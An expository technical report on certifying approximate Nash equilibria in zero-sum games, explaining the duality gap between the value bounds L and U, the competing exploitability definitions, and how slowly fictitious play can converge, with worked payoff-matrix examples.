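# Certifying approximate equilibria from upper and lower bounds on a game's value

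## What does it mean to solve a zero-sum game, exactly or approximately?

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Two-player poker with no house fee is an example. Solving such a game means finding how much each player can guarantee on average, and how to play to get it. A computer can do this exactly for small games. For large ones, most programs start from crude strategies and improve them round by round. Many of these programs keep a lower and an upper bound on the game's value to the first player, and stop when the two bounds are within a chosen tolerance, written ε, of each other. Whether the resulting strategies can be trusted depends on what the two bounds measure.

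### A two-by-two example

In the simplest games, both players move once, at the same time. Player 1 picks a row from a table of numbers called the payoff matrix, player 2 picks a column, and player 2 pays player 1 the number where the two cross. If the number is negative, player 1 pays player 2. Player 1 wants the payoff to be large, and player 2 wants it to be small.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
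| Row 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −2 | 2 |

If player 1 always chooses row 1, an opponent who knows this will choose column 2 and collect 1, so row 1 guarantees only −1. Row 2 guarantees only −2. Player 2 could pay as much as 3 with column 1 but at most 2 with column 2. With fixed choices, then, player 1 can guarantee −1 and player 2 can limit the payment to 2. Who gains the difference between these bounds depends on which player better predicts the other's choice.

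A mixed strategy chooses an action at random, with probabilities that the player sets. Let player 1 play row 1 with probability p. The average payoff is 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 against column 1, and −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p against column 2. As p grows, the first average rises and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at p = 1/2, where both are 1/2. The mix (1/2, 1/2) therefore earns 1/2 on average against either column, and also against any mixture of the columns, since a mixture averages the two payoffs. This worst-case average is the strategy's guarantee.

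Player 2 can do the same calculation. If player 2 plays column 1 with probability q, player 1 earns 4q − 1 on average from row 1 and 2 − 4q from row 2. These are equal at q = 3/8, where both are 1/2. By playing (3/8, 5/8), player 2 loses 1/2 on average whichever row player 1 plays.

So player 1 can secure 1/2, and player 2 can prevent player 1 from securing more. This number is called the value of the game, v. The two mixes are optimal strategies, and the game is solved exactly.

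A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a fixed opponent strategy. If player 2 played (1/2, 1/2), row 1 would earn 1 on average and row 2 would earn 0, so row 1 would be the best response and would earn twice the game's value. Computing the opponent's best response to a strategy gives that strategy's worst-case payoff.

### The minimax theorem

The max-min of the game is the most that player 1 can guarantee, which is the maximum, over player 1's strategies, of the minimum payoff that player 2 can force. The min-max is the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1. The max-min is never greater than the min-max. If player 1 has a strategy that always yields at least a, and player 2 has one that never concedes more than b, then the payoff when they play these strategies is at least a and at most b, so a ≤ b. The max-min can be much smaller than the min-max, as with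 the fixed choices above, where the max-min is −1 and the min-max is 2.

John von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved the reverse inequality for finite games in which both players may use mixed strategies. Max-min and min-max are then equal, and each player has an optimal mixed strategy that attains this value. For a solver that bounds the value from both sides, the theorem guarantees that some pair of strategies passes the stopping test for any tolerance. Otherwise, the lower and upper bounds might stay some distance apart however long the solver ran.

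The theorem gives no method for finding that pair. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) follows the 1928 proof step by step. The proof is an existence argument that, at its crucial points, assumes no suitable point exists and derives a contradiction. Kjeldsen also argues that von Neumann did not yet see the link to systems of linear inequalities, which computers now use to solve small games. The solution concept has been criticized as too defensive, because it identifies the best a player can do in the worst case. Against a weak opponent, an optimal strategy may win less than another strategy would.

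### Equilibrium and ε-equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium consists of one optimal strategy for each player. Conversely, any optimal strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy of the other, and every such pair has payoff v (Moon, 2026, *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*).

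An ε-equilibrium relaxes this by requiring only that neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. In the example, let player 1 play (1/2, 1/2) and player 2 play (2/5, 3/5). The average payoff is 1/2. Player 1 could earn 3/5 by switching to row 1, a gain of 1/10. Player 2 can gain nothing, because (1/2, 1/2) earns player 1 an average of 1/2 against every column. The pair is therefore a 0.1-equilibrium. Its payoff equals the value of the game even though player 2's strategy is not optimal, so the payoff alone does not show how close a pair is to equilibrium.

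Papers define an ε-equilibrium differently. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Direct Second-Order Method for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, limit each player's possible gain to ε, as this report does, although their row player is the one who minimises. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding*, require the two players' possible gains to add up to at most ε. A pair of strategies from which each player could gain 0.1 is a 0.1-equilibrium by the first definition and only a 0.2-equilibrium by the second. The sum of the gains equals the gap between the most that player 2's strategy concedes and what player 1's strategy guarantees, so a gap of at most ε proves that the pair is an ε-equilibrium.

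How small ε should be depends on the stakes. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015), Bowling, Burch and colleagues proposed a threshold for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Under older definitions by Allis, a game is ultra-weakly solved when its value is known, and weakly solved when there are also strategies that achieve the value from the opening position. Neither fits a game whose value a program can only approximate, so they added a third term. A game is essentially weakly solved if a human lifetime of play could not show, with statistical confidence, that the strategy is inexact. They took a lifetime to be 70 years of play by a perfect opponent, at 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day. Over those 61 million hands, the luck of the cards would hide a loss of up to about a thousandth of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. Their strategy fell short of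 the game's value by 0.986 thousandths. Using a lifetime is a convention, and a casino running many tables at once might want a stricter threshold.

### Games with more than one move

The standard model for a game with many moves, such as poker, is a game tree. It starts from a single opening position and branches at every decision and every chance event, such as the deal of a card. Each leaf carries a payoff. In many games the players cannot see everything that has happened, so the model groups positions that the player to move cannot tell apart into information sets. In Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, a player who holds the queen does not know whether the opponent holds the jack or the king, so those two positions form one information set and the player has to act the same way in both. Two-player limit hold'em has 3.16 × 10^17 positions but only 3.19 × 10^14 information sets, because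 many positions look alike to the player who must act.

A strategy in a game tree assigns each information set a probability distribution over the available actions. Von Neumann showed how to turn a game tree into a matrix. He treated a strategy as a complete plan, with a decision for every situation that might arise, and averaged the payoffs over chance events. Each plan of player 1 becomes a row and each plan of player 2 a column, so the minimax theorem applies.

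Other games have no natural last move. The players move between states, such as positions on a board or levels of a resource, and each state has its own payoff matrix. Their choices in a state determine the payment and the probability of moving to each next state. Because play may go on forever, there must be a rule for adding up the payments. The most common rule, discounting, multiplies a payment t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a fixed number below 1, so that distant payments count for less and the total stays finite. If two players repeat the example matrix forever with γ = 0.9, the value is 1/2 + 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.81 × 1/2 + ... = 5.

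Without discounting, a game may have no optimal strategy. Everett gave an example based on matching pennies. Player 2 hides a penny heads up or tails up, and player 1 guesses which. A correct guess wins the penny and ends the game. If player 1 wrongly guesses heads, the game ends with no payment, and if player 1 wrongly guesses tails, they play again. Endless play pays nothing. Suppose player 1 guesses heads with probability 0.01 each round and tails otherwise. If the penny is always heads up, player 1 eventually wins with certainty. If it is tails up, player 1 wins at once with probability 0.99. The strategy therefore guarantees 0.99, and guessing heads with a smaller positive probability brings the guarantee as close to 1 as desired. No strategy guarantees exactly 1, because player 2 can play heads forever against a player who never guesses heads, and any guess of heads loses the chance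 to win if the penny is tails up that round. The game therefore has value 1 and an ε-equilibrium for every ε above zero, but no exact equilibrium.

### Why solvers iterate, and the trouble with stopping

A matrix game can be solved as a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. In the example, player 1 chooses p between 0 and 1 and a number z to make z as large as possible, subject to 5p − 2 ≥ z and 2 − 3p ≥ z. Standard software solves such problems exactly.

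A game's matrix can be too large to write down. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards, has only 288 information sets but more than 10^86 complete plans. The sequence form avoids the matrix by describing a strategy through the sequences of moves it makes, so the linear program grows in proportion to the size of the game tree. Memory is the next obstacle, because efficient linear-programming methods need memory that grows with the square of the number of information sets, according to Bowling and colleagues.

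An iterative solver, which improves a pair of strategies step by step, can get by with much less. The best-known family for poker is counterfactual regret minimisation. It plays the game against itself and records, for each action at each information set, how much better off the player would have been with that action. It then favours the actions it has most reason to regret not taking. Its memory grows only in proportion to the number of information sets. (For limit hold'em that still came to 262 terabytes before compression.)

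This is a practical preference, with exceptions. Zhang and Sandholm rewrote the payoff matrix as a product of two much sparser matrices, and linear-programming software then solved some large poker endgames exactly, in times competitive with those of specialised iterative solvers. Five years later, Yang and colleagues still describe exact linear programming as impractical at large scale.

Iterative methods have no definite end point. Fictitious play, the oldest of them, shows the problem. In each round, both players choose a best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions, and each player's own frequencies are their current strategy. On the example matrix, with both players starting from their first action and breaking ties in its favour, player 1's frequencies reach the optimal (1/2, 1/2) after six rounds but drift to (3/8, 5/8) after eight. Player 2's frequencies are exactly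 optimal after eight rounds, then move away in round nine.

Robinson proved in 1951 that in every finite zero-sum game, for any ε, there is a round after which the frequencies of fictitious play stay within ε of the set of equilibria. The theorem does not identify that round, which can be very late. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs a game in which the gap after t rounds shrinks only in proportion to t^(−1/k). The game for k = 8 has 76 actions per player, and halving its gap takes roughly 2^8 = 256 times as many rounds. Robinson's theorem therefore does not guarantee that the strategies are close to equilibrium even after a million rounds.

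In fictitious play, small changes in the strategies are not a sound reason to stop, because round t can shift a frequency by at most 1/t. By round 1,000 no frequency moves by more than 0.001 per round in any game, however large the gap still is. The frequencies may also never settle on fixed values. Moon proves that this happens, however the players break ties, when a player's optimal strategies fill a whole region, all of them use every action, and the player starts outside that region. For example, the game with rows (1, 0, 1/4) and (0, 1, 1/4) has value 1/4, and every mix that gives row 1 a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 is optimal. If player 1 starts outside this region, the player's frequencies approach it but never settle.

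Moon considers players who do not know the payoffs and can observe only past play, and leaves open what they should look for instead. A program that has the payoff matrix can compute each strategy's worst case directly. In the example, after eight rounds, player 1's frequencies are (3/8, 5/8). By playing them, player 1 earns −1/8 on average against column 1 and 7/8 against column 2, and so guarantees an average of at least −1/8. Player 2, using the frequencies from the same rounds, concedes an average of 1/2 against either row. The value must therefore lie between −1/8 and 1/2, which a few multiplications are enough to check.

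## Why does a small gap between the bounds prove an ε-equilibrium?

The same few multiplications also give an upper bound on how much either player could gain by switching strategy. The four-line proof holds regardless of how the two strategies were found.

### The proof

Let u(x, y) be player 1's average payoff when player 1 plays x and player 2 plays y. Let L be the lowest average payoff x can get against any strategy of player 2, and let U be the highest that any strategy of player 1 can get against y.

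In the example matrix, with rows (3, −1) and (−2, 2), take x = (0.55, 0.45) and y = (0.4, 0.6). Strategy x earns 0.75 on average against column 1 and 0.35 against column 2, so L = 0.35. Against y, row 1 earns 0.60 and row 2 earns 0.40, so U = 0.60. If player 1 plays x and player 2 plays y, player 1 earns 0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.51.

1. L ≤ u(x, y), because L is x's worst result over all opponent strategies, and y is one of them. (0.35 ≤ 0.51.)
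2. u(x, y) ≤ U, because U is the best result that any strategy has against y, and x is one of those strategies. (0.51 ≤ 0.60.)
3. By switching alone, player 1 can raise the payoff from u(x, y) to U and no further. The gain is U − u(x, y), which by line 1 is at most U − L. (0.60 − 0.51 = 0.09.)
4. By switching alone, player 2 can cut the payment from u(x, y) to L and no further. The gain is u(x, y) − L, which by line 2 is at most U − L. (0.51 − 0.35 = 0.16.)

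Neither player can gain more than the gap, U − L, by switching strategies. The gap is 0.25 here. If it is at most ε, the pair is an ε-equilibrium. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (2026) calls this a standard fact and proves it by adding and subtracting the payoff: U − L = (U − u(x, y)) + (u(x, y) − L). The bracketed terms are the two players' gains, and neither is negative.

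A checker needs to find only two best responses, one to each strategy. It can search single rows or columns and ignore mixtures, since some single row or column always does at least as well as any mixture. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, finding each best response takes m × n multiplications.

The four lines use neither the value v nor the minimax theorem. A separate argument shows that v lies between L and U. Player 1 can secure L by playing x, so the max-min is at least L. Player 2 can hold player 1 to U by playing y, so the min-max is at most U. The max-min never exceeds the min-max, so both lie between L and U. By von Neumann's theorem both equal v, so L ≤ v ≤ U. Even in a game where the theorem failed, a pair with a gap of ε would show that the max-min and the min-max are within ε of each other.

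Both best responses must be computed over every strategy in the game. If a program overlooked row 1, it would calculate the most that y concedes as 0.40, which is below the true value of 0.50 and so is not an upper bound. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) describes a solver that works with a growing pool of strategies. The paper distinguishes the solver's exploitability against the pool from its exploitability in the full game, and the convergence rate it proves is for the pool.

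### The guarantee for each player

Suppose the gap U − L is at most ε. Since L ≤ v ≤ U, we have L ≥ U − ε ≥ v − ε, so x earns at least v − ε on average against any opponent. Similarly, U ≤ L + ε ≤ v + ε, so y concedes at most v + ε on average. *Quantum algorithms for zero-sum games* (2019) calls such strategies ε-optimal.

This guarantee is stronger than the definition of an ε-equilibrium requires, because it holds for x even if player 2 switches from y to a very different strategy. It covers only payoffs, so the probabilities in x may still be far from those of any optimal strategy.

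In the example, where v = 0.50, x guarantees 0.15 less than the value and y can concede 0.10 more than it. These two exploitabilities add up to the gap of 0.25, as do the gains of 0.09 and 0.16. The individual numbers differ because the gains are measured from the pair's payoff, 0.51, and the exploitabilities from the value. A solver can always compute the gains, but it can compute the exploitabilities separately only if v is known, which it usually is not.

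The midpoint of the bounds also gives an estimate of the value. Since v lies between L and U, the midpoint is within half the gap of v, and so within ε/2 when the gap is at most ε. Here the midpoint is 0.475, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.125 and a true error of 0.025. The pair's payoff is closer to v in this example, but in general it can be off by the whole gap.

### The converse, and its factor of two

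If (x, y) is an ε-equilibrium, then U − u(x, y) ≤ ε and u(x, y) − L ≤ ε. Adding these gives U − L ≤ 2ε. Yang and colleagues state both directions. *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) proves both in a form that also covers games a program has only partly explored.

The factor of two is unavoidable because an ε-equilibrium can have a gap of 2ε. Consider a game where player 1's payoffs are (0, 0) in row 1 and (−0.1, −0.2) in row 2. Player 1 can always get 0 by choosing row 1 and can never get more, so the value is 0. Suppose player 1 chooses row 2 and player 2 chooses column 1, for a payoff of −0.1. Each player could gain 0.1 by switching, so the pair is a 0.1-equilibrium. But row 2 guarantees player 1 only −0.2, so L = −0.2, and column 1 limits player 1 to 0, so U = 0. The gap is therefore 0.2.

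A stopping rule based on the gap is therefore conservative. The pair with payoff 0.51 is already a 0.16-equilibrium, yet a solver that stops at a gap of 0.2 would continue. *Projected Variational Quantum Extragradient for Zero-Sum Games* (2026), which calls the gap a computable certificate, states that the gap is at least the larger of the two gains and at most twice as large. A solver could test the larger gain instead and sometimes stop sooner. It would still return an ε-equilibrium, but each strategy would then secure its side of the value only to within 2ε.

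### Four numbers under one name

Published values of ε are hard to compare because papers measure the same pair of strategies in different ways. Many use "exploitability" for a number that describes the pair, while this report uses it for a single strategy. For x = (0.55, 0.45) and y = (0.4, 0.6), the common definitions give the following values.

| Quantity | For this pair | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
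| Sum of the two gains, U − L | 0.25 | duality gap, Nash gap, NashConv, exploitability |
| Average of the two gains, (U − L)/2 | 0.125 | exploitability |
| Larger of the two gains | 0.16 | exploitability |
| Larger of the two shortfalls from the value | 0.15 | exploitability |

Wang and colleagues use the sum. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used library of games and learning algorithms, calls the sum NashConv and uses exploitability only for the average. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) also uses the average, which it writes as half the difference between the two best-response payoffs. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) uses the larger gain.

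*Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) uses two of the definitions. The main text uses the larger gain, and a footnote on two-player zero-sum games uses the larger shortfall from the value. The larger gain and larger shortfall are 0.16 and 0.15 for the example pair, and 0.1 and 0.2 for the row 2, column 1 pair in the small game above.

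The average is the easiest to misread because it can be smaller than what one of the players can gain. The example pair has an average of 0.125, but player 2 can gain 0.16, so it is not a 0.125-equilibrium. In *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) hide a detectable signature in a game-playing program by slightly altering the payoffs it learns from. They use average exploitability to report how much this weakens the program's play. They note that an average exploitability of ε means a 2ε-equilibrium, and they state their theorem in terms of 2ε.

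Halving the sum of the two gains gives their average exactly, but the larger gain alone gives only a range for the sum. If a paper reports a largest gain of 0.16, the gap could be anything from 0.16 to 0.32. Walton and Lisy (2021) had to reconcile different measures in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*, where they reran the library's algorithms and compared the results with those in the original papers. Those papers could use either exploitability or NashConv, and for poker possibly thousandths of a big blind per hand, so Walton and Lisy first converted everything to the averaged form.

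The payoff scale matters at least as much. Payoffs in the example matrix run from −2 to 3, a range of 5. *A Descent-based method on the Duality Gap for solving zero-sum games* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2025) assumes payoffs between 0 and 1, and on that scale the gap of 0.25 becomes 0.05. On a scale from −1 to 1 it becomes 0.1. Rescaling doesn't change the strategies or the quality of play, but reporting gaps on different scales could make one solver look five times as accurate as another.

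The sum has a mathematical advantage over the larger gain because the payoff u(x, y) cancels when the two gains are added, leaving one term that depends only on y minus one that depends only on x. Fasoulakis and colleagues use this to prove that the gap is convex, meaning that the gap of the average of two strategy pairs is at most the average of their gaps. Their algorithm reduces the gap directly, step by step. Related methods for games with general payoffs reduce the larger gain instead.

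### Why bounds on the value alone certify no strategy

In the theorem, L and U belong to particular strategies. Bounds on v that come from anywhere else can be perfectly correct and still say nothing about how to play. Symmetric games make this plain, and Shapley, in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, gives a good one:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
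| Row 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Row 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 4 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

We can swap the players' roles by matching each player's first action with the other player's second, the second with the third, the third with the fourth and the fourth with the first. This only reverses the sign of every payoff, so the two players are in the same position. Whatever player 1 can secure, player 2 can secure too, so v = −v and the value is 0. This gives the bounds L = U = 0 on the value without examining any strategy.

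A program that stopped there would have no strategy to play. Row 2 can lose 2, and an even mix of all four rows can lose 1/2 on average. An even mix of rows 1 and 3 is optimal for player 1 and earns 1, 0, 1 and 0 against the four columns. An even mix of columns 2 and 4 is optimal for player 2 and never concedes more than 0. Shapley uses symmetry to show that some solution has the form (a, b, a, b) for one player and (b, a, b, a) for the other, which helps to find these strategies, but a and b still have to be computed from the payoffs.

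Knowing a game's value is not generally enough to find its optimal strategies. *Matrix Games, Linear Programming, and Linear Approximation* turns any game with m rows and n columns into a symmetric game in which each player has m + n + 1 actions, and whose optimal strategies encode both the value and the optimal strategies of the original. The two-by-two example becomes a game with five actions per player. Every symmetric game has value zero, so if knowing the value were enough to find the strategies, writing down the symmetric version would be enough to solve any matrix game.

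The games that Abernethy and colleagues use to show how slow fictitious play can be are also symmetric. Both players choose the same action in every round, so their frequencies are equal and L = −U. The midpoint of the bounds therefore equals the game's value, 0, from the first round, but the gap may take an enormous number of rounds to close.

Knowing the value lets us separate the two players' exploitabilities. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines each player's exploitability as the distance from the value, and notes that the video games in its experiments are symmetric and so have value 0. In such a game, one best response is enough to rate one player's strategy. If x loses 0.1 on average against a best response, its exploitability is 0.1.

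The same mistake can occur with bounds that a solver computed itself. Suppose it runs fictitious play on the two-by-two example, records the highest L and the lowest U so far, and stops when they are equal. Player 1's frequencies after six rounds, (1/2, 1/2), give L = 1/2. Player 2's frequencies after eight rounds, (3/8, 5/8), give U = 1/2. If the solver then returns the strategies from round eight, player 1 gets (3/8, 5/8), which guarantees only −1/8. The solver should instead store the strategy that goes with each bound. L depends only on x, and U only on y, so player 1's strategy from round six and player 2's from round eight form a valid pair with a gap of zero.

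### General payoffs and more than two players

The bracket L ≤ v ≤ U requires exactly two players with directly opposed interests. Their payoffs can add up to a nonzero constant k, as when they divide a fixed prize. A program can then subtract k from the sum of the best-response payoffs, as the formula in *OpenSpiel* does. If the total varies, there may be no single value to bracket.

Hoefer's *Strategic Games and Nash Equilibrium* gives a version of the battle of the sexes in which two people each choose between two places to go. If both go to the first place, one has a cost of 1 and the other a cost of 2. If both go to the second, these costs are swapped. If they go separately, each has a cost of at least 5. Both ways of going together are equilibria, since anyone who switched alone would have a higher cost, but each player's cost is 1 in one equilibrium and 2 in the other. In a zero-sum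 game, combining one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another always gives an equilibrium, but here it sends the players to different places, where each has a cost of at least 5.

The proof relies on the game being zero-sum, where U is both the most player 1 can get against y and the most player 2 can lose by playing y. With general payoffs, player 1's best response to y might also be good for player 2, so U no longer determines what y guarantees player 2.

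Checking how much each player could gain by changing strategy still works. For each player, a program holds the other players' strategies fixed and subtracts the player's current payoff from the payoff of their best response. If no gain exceeds ε, the strategies form an ε-equilibrium by definition. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* does this with a separate payoff matrix for each player, and Zhang and Sandholm define their certificates in the same way for any number of players.

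With three or more players, though, passing the check guarantees less, even when the payoffs add up to zero. Suppose three players each choose A or B. If one player chooses differently from the other two, that player pays 1 to each of them. Otherwise nobody pays. When all three choose A, anyone who switches alone loses 2, so this is an exact equilibrium and every gain is zero. But if two players both switch to B, the one who stays with A loses 2. The equilibrium strategy therefore doesn't guarantee a player the equilibrium payoff of 0 when both opponents switch together, and a check that changes one player's strategy at a time cannot detect this.

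Finding strategies that pass the check also becomes harder. Linear programming solves a two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time, but computing an equilibrium with general payoffs or more players is PPAD-hard, so researchers do not expect an efficient method to exist. Zhang and Sandholm note that approximate equilibria are also hard to compute in this sense, even with two players. Strategies that pass the check still form an ε-equilibrium, but there is no guarantee that an efficient solver will find them.

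Ganzfried gives an example from three-player Kuhn poker with five cards. Counterfactual regret minimisation did extremely well for several hundred rounds and then became significantly worse. Ganzfried's method, which reduces the sum of the players' gains, brought the largest gain down to 0.0016 after 20,000 rounds. Reducing the largest gain directly brought it down only to 0.0236.

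## How do solvers compute the two bounds as they run, and how fast does the gap close?

In a two-player zero-sum game, a program that can find best responses can measure the gap of any pair of strategies at any time. Solvers differ in which pair they measure and how much extra work this takes.

### Fictitious play

Fictitious play computes the bounds from how often each player has chosen each action so far, with almost no extra computation. To choose the next actions, the program already keeps a running total for every row and column of the payoff matrix. A row's total is the payoff that row would have earned against all the columns player 2 has played. A column's total is the payoff player 1's past rows would have earned against that column. Player 1 next plays the row with the largest total, and player 2 plays the column with the smallest. After t rounds, U is the largest row total divided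 by t, and L is the smallest column total divided by t.

These are the first four rounds on the example matrix, with rows (3, −1) and (−2, 2), when both players start from their first action.

| Round | Actions | Row totals | Column totals | L | U | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | row 1, column 1 | 3, −2 | 3, −1 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | row 1, column 2 | 2, 0 | 6, −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | row 1, column 2 | 1, 2 | 9, −3 | −1 | 2/3 | 5/3 |
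| 4 | row 2, column 2 | 0, 4 | 7, −1 | −1/4 | 1 | 5/4 |

In a game with m rows and n columns, updating the payoff totals takes m + n additions a round. Anyone checking the result can recompute both bounds from the final frequencies with 2mn multiplications. Moon observes that a player in fictitious play only has to know which action would have done best so far, but computing the bounds requires the payoffs themselves.

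In round four, U rises from 2/3 to 1. Player 2 has chosen column 2 three times in a row, because player 1 had played only row 1, and the new mix of (1/4, 3/4) is worse for player 2 than the round-three mix of (1/3, 2/3). The gap still falls, because L rises by more than U. The gap can also rise, and if play continues with ties broken in favour of each player's first action, it grows from 1/2 after ten rounds to 9/11 after eleven.

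The largest row total minus the smallest column total equals t times the gap, and this difference never falls. In each round the leading row and the leading column gain the same payoff, which leaves the difference between their totals unchanged, and any action that overtakes them can only widen it. The gap therefore shrinks only because t grows proportionally faster than the difference. In the example, the difference is 4 after the first two rounds, 5 from round three to round ten, and 9 in round eleven.

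### Keeping the best strategy for each player

Since either bound can get worse from one round to the next, a solver should store the best L and the best U it has found, along with the strategy that gives each one. After four rounds, the best L is −1/4, from player 1's mix (3/4, 1/4) in round four, and the best U is 2/3, from player 2's mix (1/3, 2/3) in round three. The gap between them is 2/3 + 1/4 = 11/12, compared with 5/4 for the round-four pair.

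The two players never held these strategies at the same time, but that doesn't matter because L depends only on x and U only on y. We can check the pair directly. Its payoff is 5/12, so player 1 can gain 1/4 by switching and player 2 can gain 2/3, for a total of 11/12.

The solver only needs to store one extra copy of each player's best strategy so far. The gap between the stored strategies never rises and is never larger than the current gap. After six rounds it is 1/6, while the current gap is still 5/6. The solver can keep updating its ordinary frequencies and use the stored pair only for the stopping test and the output. This works for any method in this section.

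### How slowly fictitious play can converge

Robinson's 1951 proof that fictitious play converges uses induction, removing one row or column of the matrix at a time. The induction also gives a rate, which Daskalakis and Pan spell out in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*. After t rounds of an m×n game, the gap is at most a constant times t^(−1/(m+n−2)). With ten actions per player, the exponent is −1/18, so the bound shrinks extremely slowly. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is t^(−1/2) in every game. The conjecture had some support, since related learning methods achieve that rate, and Harris later showed that a continuous-time version of fictitious play converges faster, at 1/t.

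In 2014 Daskalakis and Pan refuted the strong form of the conjecture, which allows the players to break ties in any way. In their game, both players name a number from 1 to n, and player 1 wins 1 if the numbers match. Ties are common in this game, and Daskalakis and Pan break them in a way that keeps the gap large. With three numbers, they bring two of them level, run the slow two-number sequence inside the larger game, return to a position where player 1's counts are equal, and start again. Repeating the idea for larger n gives a gap of order t^(−1/n).

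This left open whether the conjecture holds when no adversary breaks the ties. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved in 2021 that it does for the number-matching game if players break ties by a fixed order of preference, which restores the rate t^(−1/2).

*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) settled the question with a ten-by-ten game in which no ties occur after the first round. The game is built from rock-paper-scissors, where fictitious play repeats each action in runs of 1, 3, 5, 7 rounds and so on, so K runs take K² rounds. The largest total grows by about 2/3 per run, which gives a gap of about 4/(3√t), consistent with Karlin's conjecture. Wang links three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that play stays in one copy for a while, then moves to the next. Meanwhile, the totals in the other copies shift, and each visit raises the largest total about as fast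 as if that copy had just started. After k visits, roughly k³ rounds have passed and the largest total is of order k², so the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3). The tenth action is played once, in the opening round, to set up the starting totals.

Abernethy and colleagues extend this idea to build games whose gaps shrink as t^(−1/k) for any chosen k, so no single power of t can bound the gap in all games, even without ties. To go from k to k + 1, they keep one copy of the smaller game and add 2k + 3 actions. One marks the end of a long stretch of play inside the smaller game, and the others restore its totals to their starting pattern at a higher level so that the next stretch can begin. The team developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini and checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. It is still open how slowly the gap can close in the worst game of a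 given size. With n actions, the gap in their games shrinks as roughly t^(−1/√n), while Robinson's bound allows it to shrink as slowly as t^(−1/(2n − 2)).

If the gap were exactly t^(−1/k), reaching 0.01 would take 100^k rounds.

| Rate | Where it comes from | Rounds to a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| t^(−1/2) | Karlin's conjecture | 10^4 |
| t^(−1/3) | Wang, 10 actions | 10^6 |
| t^(−1/4) | Abernethy and colleagues, 20 actions | 10^8 |
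| t^(−1/8) | Abernethy and colleagues, 76 actions | 10^16 |
| t^(−1/10) | Daskalakis and Pan, 10 actions, worst ties | 10^20 |
| t^(−1/18) | Robinson's upper bound, 10 actions | 10^36 |

These counts ignore the constant in front of the power, which can matter more than the exponent. In plain rock-paper-scissors, the formulas in Wang's paper give a gap of 0.01 for the first time at round 17,600, compared with the 10,000 implied by the table. The constant can also make the gap close sooner. In the 11-action game that Abernethy and colleagues build for k = 3, the largest payoff is about three million, and it arises only when one player chooses the opening action. Among the other actions, no payoff exceeds 7.5. Once all payoffs are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the gap stays close to 2/t for a long time and reaches 0.01 after about 200 rounds. The slow rate takes over only at far smaller gaps.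 In their game for k = 4, the first full cycle of the pattern takes about 10^67 rounds.

The stopping rule is still sound, because it doesn't use a rate. In a slow game the solver runs for longer, or runs out of time and reports a gap that is still too large. If it stops at a gap of ε, its strategies form an ε-equilibrium. But in Wang's game, with a small enough ε, a solver that ran for the number of rounds Karlin's conjecture would have justified, without measuring the gap, would stop too early and overstate its accuracy.

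### Regret, and a bound known in advance

Many newer methods guarantee a worst-case rate by controlling regret. A player's regret after T rounds is what the best fixed strategy would have earned over those rounds minus what the player actually earned. In the four rounds of fictitious play above, player 1 earned 3 − 1 − 1 + 2 = 3. Playing row 2 in every round would have earned 4, so player 1's regret is 1. Player 2 lost 3 and would have gained 1 by playing column 2 in every round, so player 2's regret is 4. The average regrets per round are 1/4 and 1, and their sum, 5/4, equals the gap in round four.

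This always happens, because payoffs are averages. Suppose the players use strategies x₁, ..., x_T and y₁, ..., y_T over T rounds, with averages x̄ and ȳ, and let w be player 1's average payoff.

1. What a fixed strategy earns on average against y₁, ..., y_T is what it earns against ȳ. The best fixed strategy therefore earns U, the most that ȳ concedes, and player 1's average regret is U − w.
2. In the same way, the best fixed strategy for player 2 holds the payment to L, the guarantee of x̄, and player 2's average regret is w − L.
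3. Adding the two gives U − L.

The gap of the average strategies is thus the sum of the two average regrets. If each player's average regret is at most ε, the gap is at most 2ε. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025) uses this rule for game trees, where the average strategies then form a 2ε-equilibrium.

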